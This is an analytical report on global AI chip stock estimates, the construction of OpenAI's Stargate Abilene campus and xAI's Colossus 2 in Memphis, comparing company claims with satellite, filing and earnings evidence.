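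Trainium is still the lowest-confidence estimate in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. That rating seems too low for Trainium2 now that Amazon has given a number. Trainium3 is a bigger problem because the model still omitted it as of February 2026, although Morgan Stanley had forecast 180,000 of them for 2025. The number of older Amazon chips is also uncertain, with estimates for 2024 ranging from 200,000 to a million, but each is only about 30% as fast as a Trainium2.

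AMD disclosed that its Instinct accelerators brought in over $5 billion of revenue in 2024. It normally combines their revenue with that of its server processors, so Epoch AI has to estimate their share. For the second quarter of 2025, Epoch assumes 25 to 40%, or $0.8 to $1.3 billion. The prices are also uncertain, because large buyers such as Microsoft get discounts.

There is no revenue model for Huawei, and the outside estimates disagree. SemiAnalysis projected 653,000 of the newer Ascend 910C chips and 152,000 of the older 910B for 2025, while Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department put all Ascend chips at 200,000, though it may have counted only those made wholly in China. Epoch AI mostly follows SemiAnalysis, because SemiAnalysis's work is the most detailed, and gives a 90% range of 450,000 to 620,000 H100e. Bernstein's figures convert to about 390,000 H100e,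 below that range. The Huawei estimate is therefore probably the weakest of the large ones, and its range should be wider.

Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, reported selling 117,436 chips in 2025. An estimated 7,200 of these were small chips for other devices, which leaves about 110,000 of its main accelerator, the Siyuan 590. The count is fairly exact, but published speeds for the chip vary. Each chip is equivalent to about a quarter of an H100, so together they add little to the world total.

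### The world total

Epoch AI published its first world total on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives the total as more than 15 million H100e. The chips alone would draw over 10 GW, about twice New York City's average power consumption.

In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the stock at about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. This is 5 million more than the January figure because the January data covered Nvidia's sales only up to October 2025, while the later figure covered the whole year. The two large revisions described above hardly changed the total, since the new TPU mix added about 0.8 million H100e and the cut to Trainium2 removed about 0.7 million.

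No equally direct figure exists for 2026, but the published growth rate gives one. Adding up the quarterly estimates that Epoch AI published in late January 2026, with Trainium2 reduced to the later count, gives 12.2 million H100e in mid-2025. Li found that the stock grew 2.6-fold over the following year, which would bring it to about 32 million in mid-2026. The same sums give the earlier rows of this table:

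| Date | Stock | Growth over twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 1.6 million H100e | |
| Mid-2024 | 3.5 million H100e | |
| End of 2024 | 6.7 million H100e | 4.3× |
| Mid-2025 | 12.2 million H100e | 3.4× |
| End of 2025 | about 20 million H100e | 3.0× |
| Mid-2026 | about 32 million H100e | 2.6× |

The early growth rates are somewhat too high because Epoch AI's data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin in 2024. Epoch AI considers the effect small and says these makers accounted for less than 10% of production in the first quarter of 2024, but its own table shows that they supplied about 25% of that quarter's H100e. More than half of the increase in quarterly sales between late 2023 and early 2024 comes from adding these makers to the data.

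The stock also includes chips that were not yet running. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025 if chips take one quarter to go into service, and about 12 million if they take two. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and was done "within weeks" by the end of the year. But Nvidia can book a sale before the cloud company receives the hardware, for example when it sells to a server maker, so the full delay between sale and operation may be longer than CoreWeave's installation time.

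### Owners, old chips and missing chips

By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 14 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 71% of the stock, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned the most, roughly 5 million, and Epoch AI attributes that lead to TPUs. Meta owned about 2.3 million, and the other three owned nearly 7 million combined.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. Who owns the chips is a poor guide to who uses them, because the owners rent out much of their capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own very little of the hardware they use.

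The total still includes retired chips, but so far they make little difference. If every chip sold before 2024 had been scrapped, the total at the end of 2025 would fall by 1.6 million H100e, or 8%. Many of those chips are probably still in use, since chips typically last three to six years. Including retired chips will matter more if growth slows. With deliveries growing 2.5-fold a year, chips more than four years old make up under 3% of everything delivered. If deliveries grew by only 30% a year for long enough, chips that old would make up 35%.

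On the other hand, the total of 20 million H100e leaves out chips from designers that Epoch AI doesn't track. Epoch believes these account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, which would add at most 2.2 million H100e. Meta had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips by March 2026, but most were probably older models, each with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Intel hoped to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100, but probably fell short, since it wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory in the middle of that year. Microsoft also has its own chip, and start-ups such as Cerebras sell smaller numbers. The 10% estimate is based on limited research into each company, and Broadcom's orders from OpenAI and Meta could make it out of date in 2027.

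The count also excludes gaming GPUs. Some people use them for small AI jobs, but data-centre products have recently brought in close to 90% of Nvidia's revenue.

### Why the published growth rates differ

Epoch AI has published growth rates between 2.3 and 3.3 within two years. They mostly measure different things.

| Published | What grew | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Stock of Nvidia chips | Since 2019 | 2.3× |
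| January 2026 | Quarterly sales, all tracked designers | Since 2022 | 3.3× (90% range 2.7–4.1) |
| May 2026 | Stock, all tracked designers | During 2025 | about 3× |
| May 2026 | New capacity, all tracked designers | 2025 against 2024 | 2.7× |
| October 2026 | Quarterly sales, all tracked designers | Since 2024 | 2.5× |
| November 2026 | Stock, all tracked designers | Year to mid-2026 | 2.6× |

The lowest rate covers only Nvidia and goes back to 2019, so it includes several years before ChatGPT set off the rush for chips.

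Epoch AI presented the highest figure, 3.3×, as the growth of total computing capacity, but fitted the trend to quarterly sales. It also fitted a single line to two periods with different growth rates, so the slope matches neither. In the January data, quarterly sales rose 5.9-fold in a year, from 91,000 H100e at the end of 2022 to 534,000 at the end of 2023. From early 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, they grew about 2.6-fold a year. In its October 2026 estimate, Epoch AI treats the two periods separately and puts growth in new capacity since 2024 at 2.5× a year, which means a doubling every nine months.

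The difference between stock and flow accounts for the rest. Suppose deliveries rise sixfold in one year and then 2.5-fold in every later year:

| Year | Delivered | Growth of deliveries | Stock at year's end | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | 1 | |
| 2 | 6 | 6× | 7 | 7× |
| 3 | 15 | 2.5× | 22 | 3.1× |
| 4 | 37.5 | 2.5× | 59.5 | 2.7× |
| 5 | 93.75 | 2.5× | 153.25 | 2.6× |

Deliveries grow at the same rate from year 3 onwards, but the stock's growth keeps slowing. In year 3 the delivery is large relative to the stock, most of which was delivered in the single year of the surge. As the stock grows, each delivery is smaller relative to it, and the stock's growth falls towards 2.5×. Growth of the real stock has slowed similarly, from 4.3× in 2024 to 3.0× in 2025 and 2.6× in the year to mid-2026. Most of that slowdown would have happened even if sales had kept growing at a steady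 rate.

### A slowdown in sales, or a lull between generations

Epoch AI also sees some signs that sales growth has fallen further since 2024. The change is not statistically significant, and it could reflect a pause before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which were not yet included in Nvidia's revenue at the time of the estimate.

The stock figures point to slower growth. They imply deliveries of about 8.7 million H100e in the year to mid-2025 and 19.6 million in the year to mid-2026. Deliveries therefore grew about 2.25×, compared with 3.0× the year before, though the wider coverage from 2024 inflates the 3.0× figure a little. If the 2.5× trend had continued, deliveries in the latest year would have been about 2 million H100e higher.

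But Nvidia's earlier sales also grew in steps. These rates come from the quarterly estimates in Epoch AI's January data, converted to growth per year:

- 2.3× from late 2023 to the third quarter of 2024, when Nvidia sold Hopper chips
- 4.2× from then to the first quarter of 2025, as Blackwell arrived
- 1.9× from then to the third quarter of 2025, with Blackwell established

A new generation raises the computing power of each chip sold, but once it has replaced the old one, growth has to come from selling more chips. The switch from the B200 to the B300 in 2025 did not add to growth, because the B300 has the same 8-bit speed in Epoch AI's data and costs more. Slow growth between Blackwell and Rubin is therefore to be expected, even with strong demand.

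Spending did not slow either. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026 was about 2.2 times the $41 billion of a year earlier, a faster rise than the previous growth in its AI sales of roughly 70% a year. But for much of that year, a dollar bought no more 8-bit computing power than before. A lull is therefore the better explanation, though the estimates are too rough to rule out a small underlying slowdown.

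Google's TPUs show how uneven the quarterly figures can be. Their computing power rose from 0.8 million H100e in the third quarter of 2025 to about 1 million three quarters later, then doubled in one quarter when faster chips arrived. Nvidia may be at the start of a similar jump, since its first large Rubin sales came in the quarter to October 2026. The slowdown is real if deliveries in H100e still grow more slowly than 2.5× a year once Rubin makes up most of Nvidia's sales.

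## Stargate Abilene: from announcement to running chips

Finding out when chips start running requires following individual sites, because sales figures do not show it. One of the best-documented large sites is the campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI uses chips owned by Oracle. Abilene is the first site of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, and the only one of its seven US sites known to be running.

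### What OpenAI announced

On 21 January 2025 OpenAI presented Stargate as a new company that would invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure in the United States over four years, with $100 billion to follow "immediately". OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) lists the Japanese investment company SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the investor MGX as the first funders. It gives no capacity in gigawatts and no completion date for any site. The gigawatts came later:

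| Date | OpenAI's figure | Status OpenAI gave it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Over 5 GW | "Under development", towards a pledge of 10 GW |
| September 2025 | Nearly 7 GW | "Planned", with 10 GW to be secured by the end of 2025 |
| April 2026 | More than 10 GW | Secured |
| August 2026 | A further 10 GW | Leased |

OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) describes the January pledge as $500 billion invested in 10 GW over four years. By April 2026, the pledge had become "securing" 10 GW by 2029, according to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). This is a much easier target, because a company can sign a contract years before the site has power. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) reports that OpenAI met it by signing contracts. These include 2 GW from Amazon, according to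 The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. Bloomberg also reports that Stargate had turned from a joint venture into a catchall brand for all of OpenAI's data-centre plans.

OpenAI probably missed its target of securing 10 GW by the end of 2025. It said in late April that it had added more than 3 GW in the previous 90 days, and a week earlier Converge Digest's *OpenAI Targets 30GW AI Compute Buildout by 2030* (2026) had put the capacity identified so far at just over 8 GW. That would leave roughly 7 GW in late January.

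The September 2025 figures also show how easily such totals can go wrong. OpenAI said that three new Oracle sites and a possible 600 MW expansion near Abilene could deliver over 5.5 GW. Oracle's (2025) fact sheet for the same day gives the same total but includes the existing Abilene campus, a difference of 1.2 GW. Oracle's version is more plausible, because two further SoftBank sites were to add 1.5 GW, which brings the total to about 7 GW only if the existing campus is already included.

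Abilene accounts for 1.2 GW of the 10 GW. The developer Lancium broke ground there at the end of 2022 on what it had first planned as a bitcoin farm, according to CommercialSearch's *Crusoe Builds AI Data Center in North Texas*. Crusoe, which builds AI infrastructure, started on the data centre in June 2024. Oracle was going to lease the site and pass it on to Microsoft for OpenAI's use, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Crusoe begins construction on second phase of Abilene, Texas data center campus*. Work on the data centre had been under way for seven months when OpenAI announced Stargate, which partly explains why Abilene is so far ahead of the other sites.

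### Measuring a site from above

Epoch AI follows construction with two kinds of satellite image. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are coarse but frequent, and good enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were completed. Epoch AI buys commercial images to see the equipment, ideally at 30 centimetres per pixel or better.

Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof; rows of backup generators beside it; and a substation nearby. At Abilene the cooling units are air-cooled chillers with 24 fans each.

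Permits and other filings add details that can't be seen from above. In January 2025, Crusoe applied for an air permit for a gas plant at Abilene, according to Cleanview, which tracks power projects. Air permit applications often include blueprints and the number of planned buildings, and Texas building filings give expected completion dates.

The cooling units are the most useful feature for estimating power, because nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, which the cooling has to remove. Epoch AI fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It estimates each unit's capacity from the type of cooling, the number and diameter of the fans and the floor area. Then:

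*IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. It is greater than 1 but smaller than peak PUE.

A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their combined cooling capacity is 210.5 MW according to the model. A permit lists their water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW. With Google's default peak PUE of 1.2, the building's IT power would be between 175 and 210 MW.

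Epoch AI found only two cases with a known cooling capacity, and its model was almost exactly right in both. In other cases, it compared the model with different estimates, such as those based on the number of chips, and the model's results were 77% to 118% of those estimates. These tests are weaker than they look because Epoch AI had already tuned the model on the reference data after larger initial errors. Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be from half to twice the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI's usual error margin for IT power, a factor of 1.4, is a sensible compromise between the errors in the tests and this wider range.

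Errors can be much larger if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the model doesn't work for them.

Abilene's power capacity is easier to estimate because several kinds of evidence exist. Epoch AI has six estimates of facility power per building, drawn from reported capacities and from its cooling and chip models. They range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. For eight buildings, that gives a range of 1.1 to 1.5 GW and a chosen value of 1.18 GW, close to Crusoe's 1.2 GW. The match does not independently confirm Crusoe's figure, because some of the six estimates are themselves reported figures.

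Each building has 103 MW of IT power, according to Crusoe. The implied peak PUE of 1.43 is reasonable for air cooling, which needs more electricity than evaporative cooling, especially in a Texas summer.

### Eight buildings in fourteen months

Epoch AI's timeline for the site, in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, has five steps:

| Date | Buildings running | IT power | Computing capacity | Main evidence for the date |
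|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 127,000 H100e | Satellite image and Crusoe's announcement |
| 24 December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 255,000 H100e | Completion date in a building filing |
| 23 May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 509,000 H100e | Images and a post by Oracle |
| 10 September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 764,000 H100e | Oracle's earnings call |
| 1 November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e | Extrapolation from earlier buildings |

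Epoch AI's estimate of computing capacity rises by the same amount with each building because it did not measure each building's capacity separately. Crusoe (2025) designed each building for up to 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, which is equivalent to 127,000 H100s at about 2.5 H100 equivalents (H100e) per chip. The satellite images mainly help to date the increases.

Oracle's accounts are a good check on the number of chips. Oracle delivered 131,000 GPUs to Abilene in the quarter to the end of August 2026, 1.9 times the previous quarter's number, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. That implies 69,000 in the earlier quarter and 200,000 over the six months, which is the number needed to fill buildings 3 to 6 at 50,000 each.

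The same figures suggest the May step is too early. Buildings 3 and 4 need 100,000 GPUs, but Oracle delivered only about 69,000 between March and the end of May. Unless some of the GPUs for these buildings had arrived before March, the campus had about 430,000 H100e at the end of May, rather than 509,000.

Epoch AI had already revised its count of operational buildings once. In its image of 24 March 2026, buildings 3 and 4 looked complete, although fewer cars were parked beside them than beside buildings 1 and 2. On 17 April, *OpenAI Stargate* (Epoch AI, 2026) counted all four as operational, with 600 MW of facility power. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational at Abilene, and Epoch AI cut its estimate to two buildings and about 300 MW. The first estimate was about twice as high because it counted two extra buildings, though its figure for power per building was about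 right. The factor of 1.4 covers only errors in the size of the equipment, so it does not account for miscounted buildings.

The last step in the table is the least certain. In March, building 8 looked roughly as building 3 had the previous September. Epoch AI reasoned that building 3 started operating seven months after that, so building 8 would be ready seven months after March, in early November. But in its timeline, Epoch AI now dates building 3's start to late May, eight months after the September image, which would move building 8 to late November. Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings on its September call and had still not confirmed them by 25 November, according to Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze*.

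The best-supported capacity for late November 2026 is therefore 618 MW of IT power and 764,000 H100e. The 824 MW and 1,019,000 H100e in Epoch AI's ranking are plausible but unconfirmed. With only six buildings, Abilene would fall from second to fourth place by computing capacity, behind New Carlisle and, very narrowly, Fairwater Atlanta.

### The promised dates

In March 2025 Crusoe expected to energise the first two buildings in the first half of that year and to complete the other six in mid-2026. Two months later, when it announced the second phase of a $15 billion joint venture to fund the campus, it gave mid-2026 as the date for energising those six buildings.

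The Abilene site met its first target date. Crusoe reported in September 2025 that the first two buildings had power within a year of the start of construction in June 2024. Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025, and OpenAI was running early training and inference jobs by July. But according to Epoch AI's dates, the buildings took another three to six months to become fully operational.

The companies' statements from September 2025 blur this difference. In a fact sheet of 23 September, Oracle listed one building as running. A week later Crusoe announced that the two-building first phase was "up and running". Both statements can be true if the second building had power and some working servers. OpenAI has since trained its model GPT-5.5 at Abilene. At the time of the announcement in April 2026, only those two buildings were in full operation.

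Whether the other six buildings were late depends on whether the mid-2026 date referred to receiving power or to becoming operational. If they had received power in mid-2026 and then needed the same three to six months, they would have become operational between September and December. Epoch AI's dates for buildings 5 to 8 fall in that period, and its dates for buildings 3 and 4 are earlier. But Crusoe's schedule does seem to have slipped. By March 2026 it expected the campus to reach 1.2 GW only by the end of the year, according to Converge Digest's *Crusoe plans 900 MW campus in Abilene to support Microsoft workloads*. Work inside buildings 5 to 8 was still going on in late July.

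Outside forecasts were also too early. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) predicted in November 2025 that Abilene would pass 1 GW of facility power in July 2026. Reaching 1 GW takes seven buildings, which on the current timeline happened in November 2026 at the earliest, four months later than predicted.

The power supply may have partly determined the pace. The site already had a 200 MW substation, which Epoch AI considered sufficient for the first two buildings. Crusoe finished 360 MW of on-site gas generation in January 2026, according to Cleanview. Together they provide about 560 MW, slightly less than the maximum of 588 MW that four buildings need. The remaining buildings probably had to wait for a new 1 GW substation, which looked complete in late July. In April 2026 the gas plant was supplying the campus alongside the grid, but Oracle eventually wants to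 use it only for backup.

### The other sites

None of the other six US sites had any computing capacity when Epoch AI last observed them in the first half of 2026. The planned figures are for facility power.

| Site | Planned | Construction began | Latest observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Late 2025 | Structural work on main buildings (June) |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Mid-2025 | Roof going onto first building (April) |
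| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Late 2025 | Foundations (March) |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Early 2026 | Foundations (February) |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Mid-2025 | Steel frame and roofing of first building (March) |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Late 2025 | Some cleared land (February) |

Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* is the source for New Mexico, and Epoch AI's April survey is the source for the other sites. All the sites except Lordstown are projected to be completed in the last quarter of 2028. Construction in New Mexico was still under way in September, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. Shackelford County is likely to open next, and Epoch AI expects 310,000 H100e there at the start of 2027.

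Official milestones can lag behind construction or run ahead of it. *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center* (Obando, 2026) reported the groundbreaking in Michigan in June, three months after satellite images had shown foundation work there. OpenAI said in September 2025 that SoftBank had broken ground on a data centre in Lordstown that was "on track to be operational next year". Five months later, no large-scale data-centre construction was visible, and the site was mainly a factory for servers and other equipment. Lordstown has since banned future data centres.

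A planned site can also change customers. The 7 GW that OpenAI announced in September 2025 included a possible 600 MW expansion at Abilene. OpenAI later decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and Crusoe is now building a 900 MW campus for Microsoft on the adjacent land, with the first building due to receive power in mid-2027. Epoch AI lists the expansion under Microsoft and expects 740,000 H100e there in September 2027 and 1.5 million in November. Adding OpenAI's September total to Microsoft's plans would count the 600 MW twice. "Abilene" can now mean either Stargate's 1.2 GW or the combined 2.1 GW.

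### How much of Stargate is running

The share of Stargate running in late November 2026 depends on the total it is measured against. This table shows that share for Abilene's six confirmed buildings and for all eight.

| Stargate total | Six buildings | Eight buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 GW, the original pledge | 9% | 12% |
| 9.6 GW, the plans for the seven US sites | 9% | 12% |
| 20 GW, including the lease of August 2026 | 4% | 6% |
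| 18.1 million H100e, the projected capacity of the seven sites | 4% | 6% |
| $500 billion | 5% | 6% |

The power rows use 147 MW per building, and the money row uses Epoch AI's estimate of capital cost, $31.2 billion for the whole campus. OpenAI has not specified whether its 10 GW is facility power or IT power. If it is IT power, all eight buildings come to 8% of it. The third row assumes that the campus described in Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, is entirely additional to the earlier 10 GW.

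The best single figure is 9 to 12%, because it compares power with power and uses OpenAI's pledge. It covers only the seven named sites. Some of the 10 GW that OpenAI had secured by April 2026 was with other suppliers and may already be partly running. The share of computing capacity is about half as large because the later sites should get newer chips, which do more arithmetic per watt.

The money row is the least reliable. The pledge of $500 billion for 10 GW works out to $50 billion per gigawatt, while Epoch AI's estimate for Abilene comes to about $27 billion per gigawatt of facility power. The pledge may cover costs that Epoch AI leaves out, or more expensive chips. Totals for single sites are usually much lower per gigawatt. Michigan's $16 billion for 1.4 GW is about $11 billion per gigawatt, which probably pays for the buildings but not the chips.

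The original four-year pledge runs to January 2029, and most of the capacity was always going to arrive late in that period, so a low share at this point does not mean the programme has failed. Abilene took 29 months from land clearing to the estimated start of its last building. The schedules for Michigan, Wisconsin and Milam County require no more gigawatts per month than Abilene achieved. Shackelford County would have to build about 25% faster than Abilene and New Mexico about 50% faster, and all five sites would have to meet their required rates at the same time.

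The first two Abilene buildings went up faster than any others Cleanview has measured, but according to its analysis, *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, the later sites are slower and more expensive than those of OpenAI's competitors. Epoch AI forecasts that the tenth and last building in Shackelford County will open in November 2028. It takes each building's completion date from state filings and adds six months for installing and testing the equipment. If that forecast slips by four months, as the one for Abilene did, the building will open in March 2029, two months after the pledge runs out.

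## Colossus 2: claimed and measured capacity

Elon Musk's AI company xAI had about 946 MW of IT power at Colossus 2, its second data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, by mid-June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). That was less than sixteen months after crews began clearing land. By comparison, Abilene's eight buildings total 824 MW and took 29 months. Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in early 2026 and made it part of SpaceXAI, so sources name the owner as either xAI or SpaceXAI.

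### Two sites in Memphis

xAI had already built one site quickly. In April 2024 it began converting a former Electrolux factory into Colossus 1, and by early September 100,000 H100s were running there. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI’s Colossus 2*, give the construction time as 122 days. The site reached 276,000 H100e and 340 MW of IT power in July 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). Epoch AI lowered its estimate to 209,000 H100e for part of that autumn, while crews were replacing chillers with cooling towers. Anthropic has rented the whole site since about June 2026.

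xAI bought a finished warehouse of about a million square feet for Colossus 2 in March 2025, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. The company therefore did not have to construct a building before installing the first chips.

| Date | IT power | Computing capacity | Chips added, according to SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 239 MW | 278,000 H100e | 110,000 GB200s |
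| April 2026 | 490 MW | 556,000 H100e | 110,000 GB300s |
| June 2026 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 H100e | At least 220,000 GB300s |
| End of November 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 H100e | |
| February 2027 (projected) | 1,531 MW | 1,824,000 H100e | |

The chip numbers come from SpaceX's S-1, the prospectus it filed before its stock-market listing in June 2026. The filing also gives the "compute power" of each group of chips, which Epoch AI takes to mean server power. The running totals are 210, 430 and 830 MW, and multiplying them by 1.14 gives the IT power in the first three rows. The satellite images mainly help date the increases, as at Abilene.

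The June row is less certain than the two above it. SpaceX described those chips as its "next phase of expansion", and Epoch AI inferred from the cooling equipment and the power plant that the company had completed that phase. The cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power and the power plant about 900 MW. Both are a little below 946 MW, but well within the margin of error.

Epoch AI raised its estimate from 946 MW to 1,246 MW in the last days of November. The site cannot have grown by 300 MW in a few days, so the change must reflect newer evidence about earlier construction. The 300 MW increase is about half of what Epoch AI had projected for the completion of a third building in February 2027. The new estimate also accounts for the 1.5 million H100e in *Trends in AI*, which seemed too high for a 946 MW site. At 1,246 MW, the site would use about 0.84 kW per H100e, similar to other sites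 with Nvidia chips.

### The gigawatt Musk announced in January

In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 had started up as the first gigawatt-scale cluster for training AI and would reach 1.5 GW by April, according to Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world* (18 January). 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that Epoch AI replied with a satellite image showing only about 350 MW of cooling capacity. Epoch AI expected the site to reach 1 GW in May.

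Whether the claim was true depends on which measure of capacity he meant. In this table, facility power is 1.4 times IT power, and average draw is 60 to 80% of IT power.

| Measure | January 2026 | When it passed 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Power secured | Over 1 GW | By September 2025 |
| Generators installed | About 495 MW | By mid-May 2026 |
| Cooling installed | About 350 MW | After mid-June 2026 |
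| Facility power | About 335 MW | Between April and mid-June 2026 |
| IT power | 239 MW | Between mid-June and late November 2026 |
| Average draw of the IT equipment | 140–190 MW | Not yet |

Only the power xAI had secured supports the claim. Bisnow, citing SemiAnalysis, reported in September 2025 that xAI had secured enough to deploy more than 1 GW. But Musk said the cluster was operating, and contracted turbines supply no power until they are running. The cooling estimate could be off by a factor of two, but even double the estimate, 700 MW, would fall far short of the claim.

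The number of chips on site is harder to check because outsiders cannot count those in storage. Musk's gigawatt claim assumed 550,000 Blackwell chips, which would need about 1.2 GW of IT power at the site's usual ratio. Some of them may have been in storage in January, but SpaceX's filing puts only 110,000 in the first cluster, and Epoch AI dates the start of the second to April. Both the company's figures and Epoch AI's therefore contradict the claim. By the end of November the site probably had 550,000 chips, because 1,475,000 H100e corresponds to about 580,000.

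Epoch AI's forecasts were more accurate than Musk's. In November 2025 it expected facility power to reach 1 GW by February 2026, which was three or four months too early. Its January forecast of May was about right. Musk forecast 1.5 GW by April, but facility power in early April was about 690 MW.

Colossus 2 was probably not the first site to reach a gigawatt. Epoch AI puts Amazon's New Carlisle site at 690,000 H100e in March 2026. Its *AI data centers updates* lists 910 MW of IT power for that capacity, or nearly 1.1 GW of facility power at the default ratio for hyperscalers.

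### A power plant across the state line

The Memphis grid could not supply Colossus 2 on xAI's schedule. In May 2025 the city's utility was still studying ways to deliver between 260 MW and 1.1 GW, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, and xAI had not made a final request. A year later the site still had no utility power and ran entirely on gas turbines at a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line.

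Most of these turbines are mounted on trailers and arrive largely assembled. A company can rent them, connect them to gas and power lines, and start generating long before a conventional plant or a new substation would be ready. When thousands of chips start or stop work together, demand can change faster than a turbine can adjust, and large batteries on the same system cover the difference. The batteries only store electricity, so their megawatts do not add to the power the site can use continuously.

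| Date | Turbines at Southaven | Capacity | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 27 | 495 MW | NAACP complaint |
| Early May 2026 | 46 | | State regulator |
| Mid-May 2026 | 59 | 1,300 MW | Cleanview, from satellite images |
| July 2026 | 69 | 1,775 MW | State regulator |

The July figures are from Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. Capacity rose by almost 1,300 MW in about seven months, or roughly 180 MW a month. At Abilene, Crusoe finished 360 MW of gas generation a year after applying for its permit.

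The last two rows are hard to reconcile, because the ten extra turbines would have to supply 475 MW, or nearly 50 MW each. The Titan 130, one of the main mobile models at the site, produces 16.5 MW. Either xAI replaced small turbines with larger ones, or Cleanview's capacity figure was too low. At a facility-to-IT power ratio of 1.4, 1,775 MW could support about 1,270 MW of IT power. This is just above Epoch AI's latest estimate of 1,246 MW, leaving almost no spare capacity when turbines need maintenance.

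SpaceX ordered $925 million of turbines in early 2026, and in April it agreed to buy mobile turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion more. The batteries cost $430 million in 2025. Together these come to less than a tenth of the $35.8 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the data centre at its June size. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity at the two Memphis sites, so less than two months of payments would cover the $2 billion purchase, and waiting years for the grid would have cost SpaceX far more in lost revenue.

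Some published costs for the site are much lower because they leave out most of the hardware. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* cites a draft of the S-1 that puts the first two clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, and suggests SpaceX could recoup its spending in under a month. At 430 MW that is about $1.2 billion, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of $18.6 billion at that stage. The lower figure almost certainly excludes the chips.

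### Permits and court decisions

At Colossus 1, xAI ran up to 35 turbines without air permits from June 2024. It removed the unpermitted ones after the Southern Environmental Law Center threatened to sue, according to International Business Times' *xAI's Memphis Data Center Sparks Outrage Over Unpermitted Gas Turbines*. Local authorities permitted 15 turbines there in July 2025.

That same month, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the Southaven turbines would not need permits. It considered them mobile, because they stood on trailers, and temporary, because each would stay less than 12 months. The NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, disagreed and sued under the federal Clean Air Act in April 2026. It estimates in its complaint that the 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and it seeks pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 per violation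 per day. xAI kept adding turbines, installing 19 between 25 March and 2 May, eight of them after the NAACP sued, according to Clubic's *Le data center xAI d'Elon Musk fonctionnerait avec près de 50 turbines*.

In May the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut the turbines down, and xAI answered that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side in June, arguing that a shutdown would threaten national security. On 19 October the court refused the department's request to end the case. The department has also filed its own claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the suit, according to *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026).

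On 30 October Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's motion to dismiss. She ruled that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under the federal rules that Mississippi has adopted, and that the state regulator's opinion does not bind the court (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The ruling lets the case continue but does not stop the turbines. According to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, the judge had yet to decide on the emergency order.

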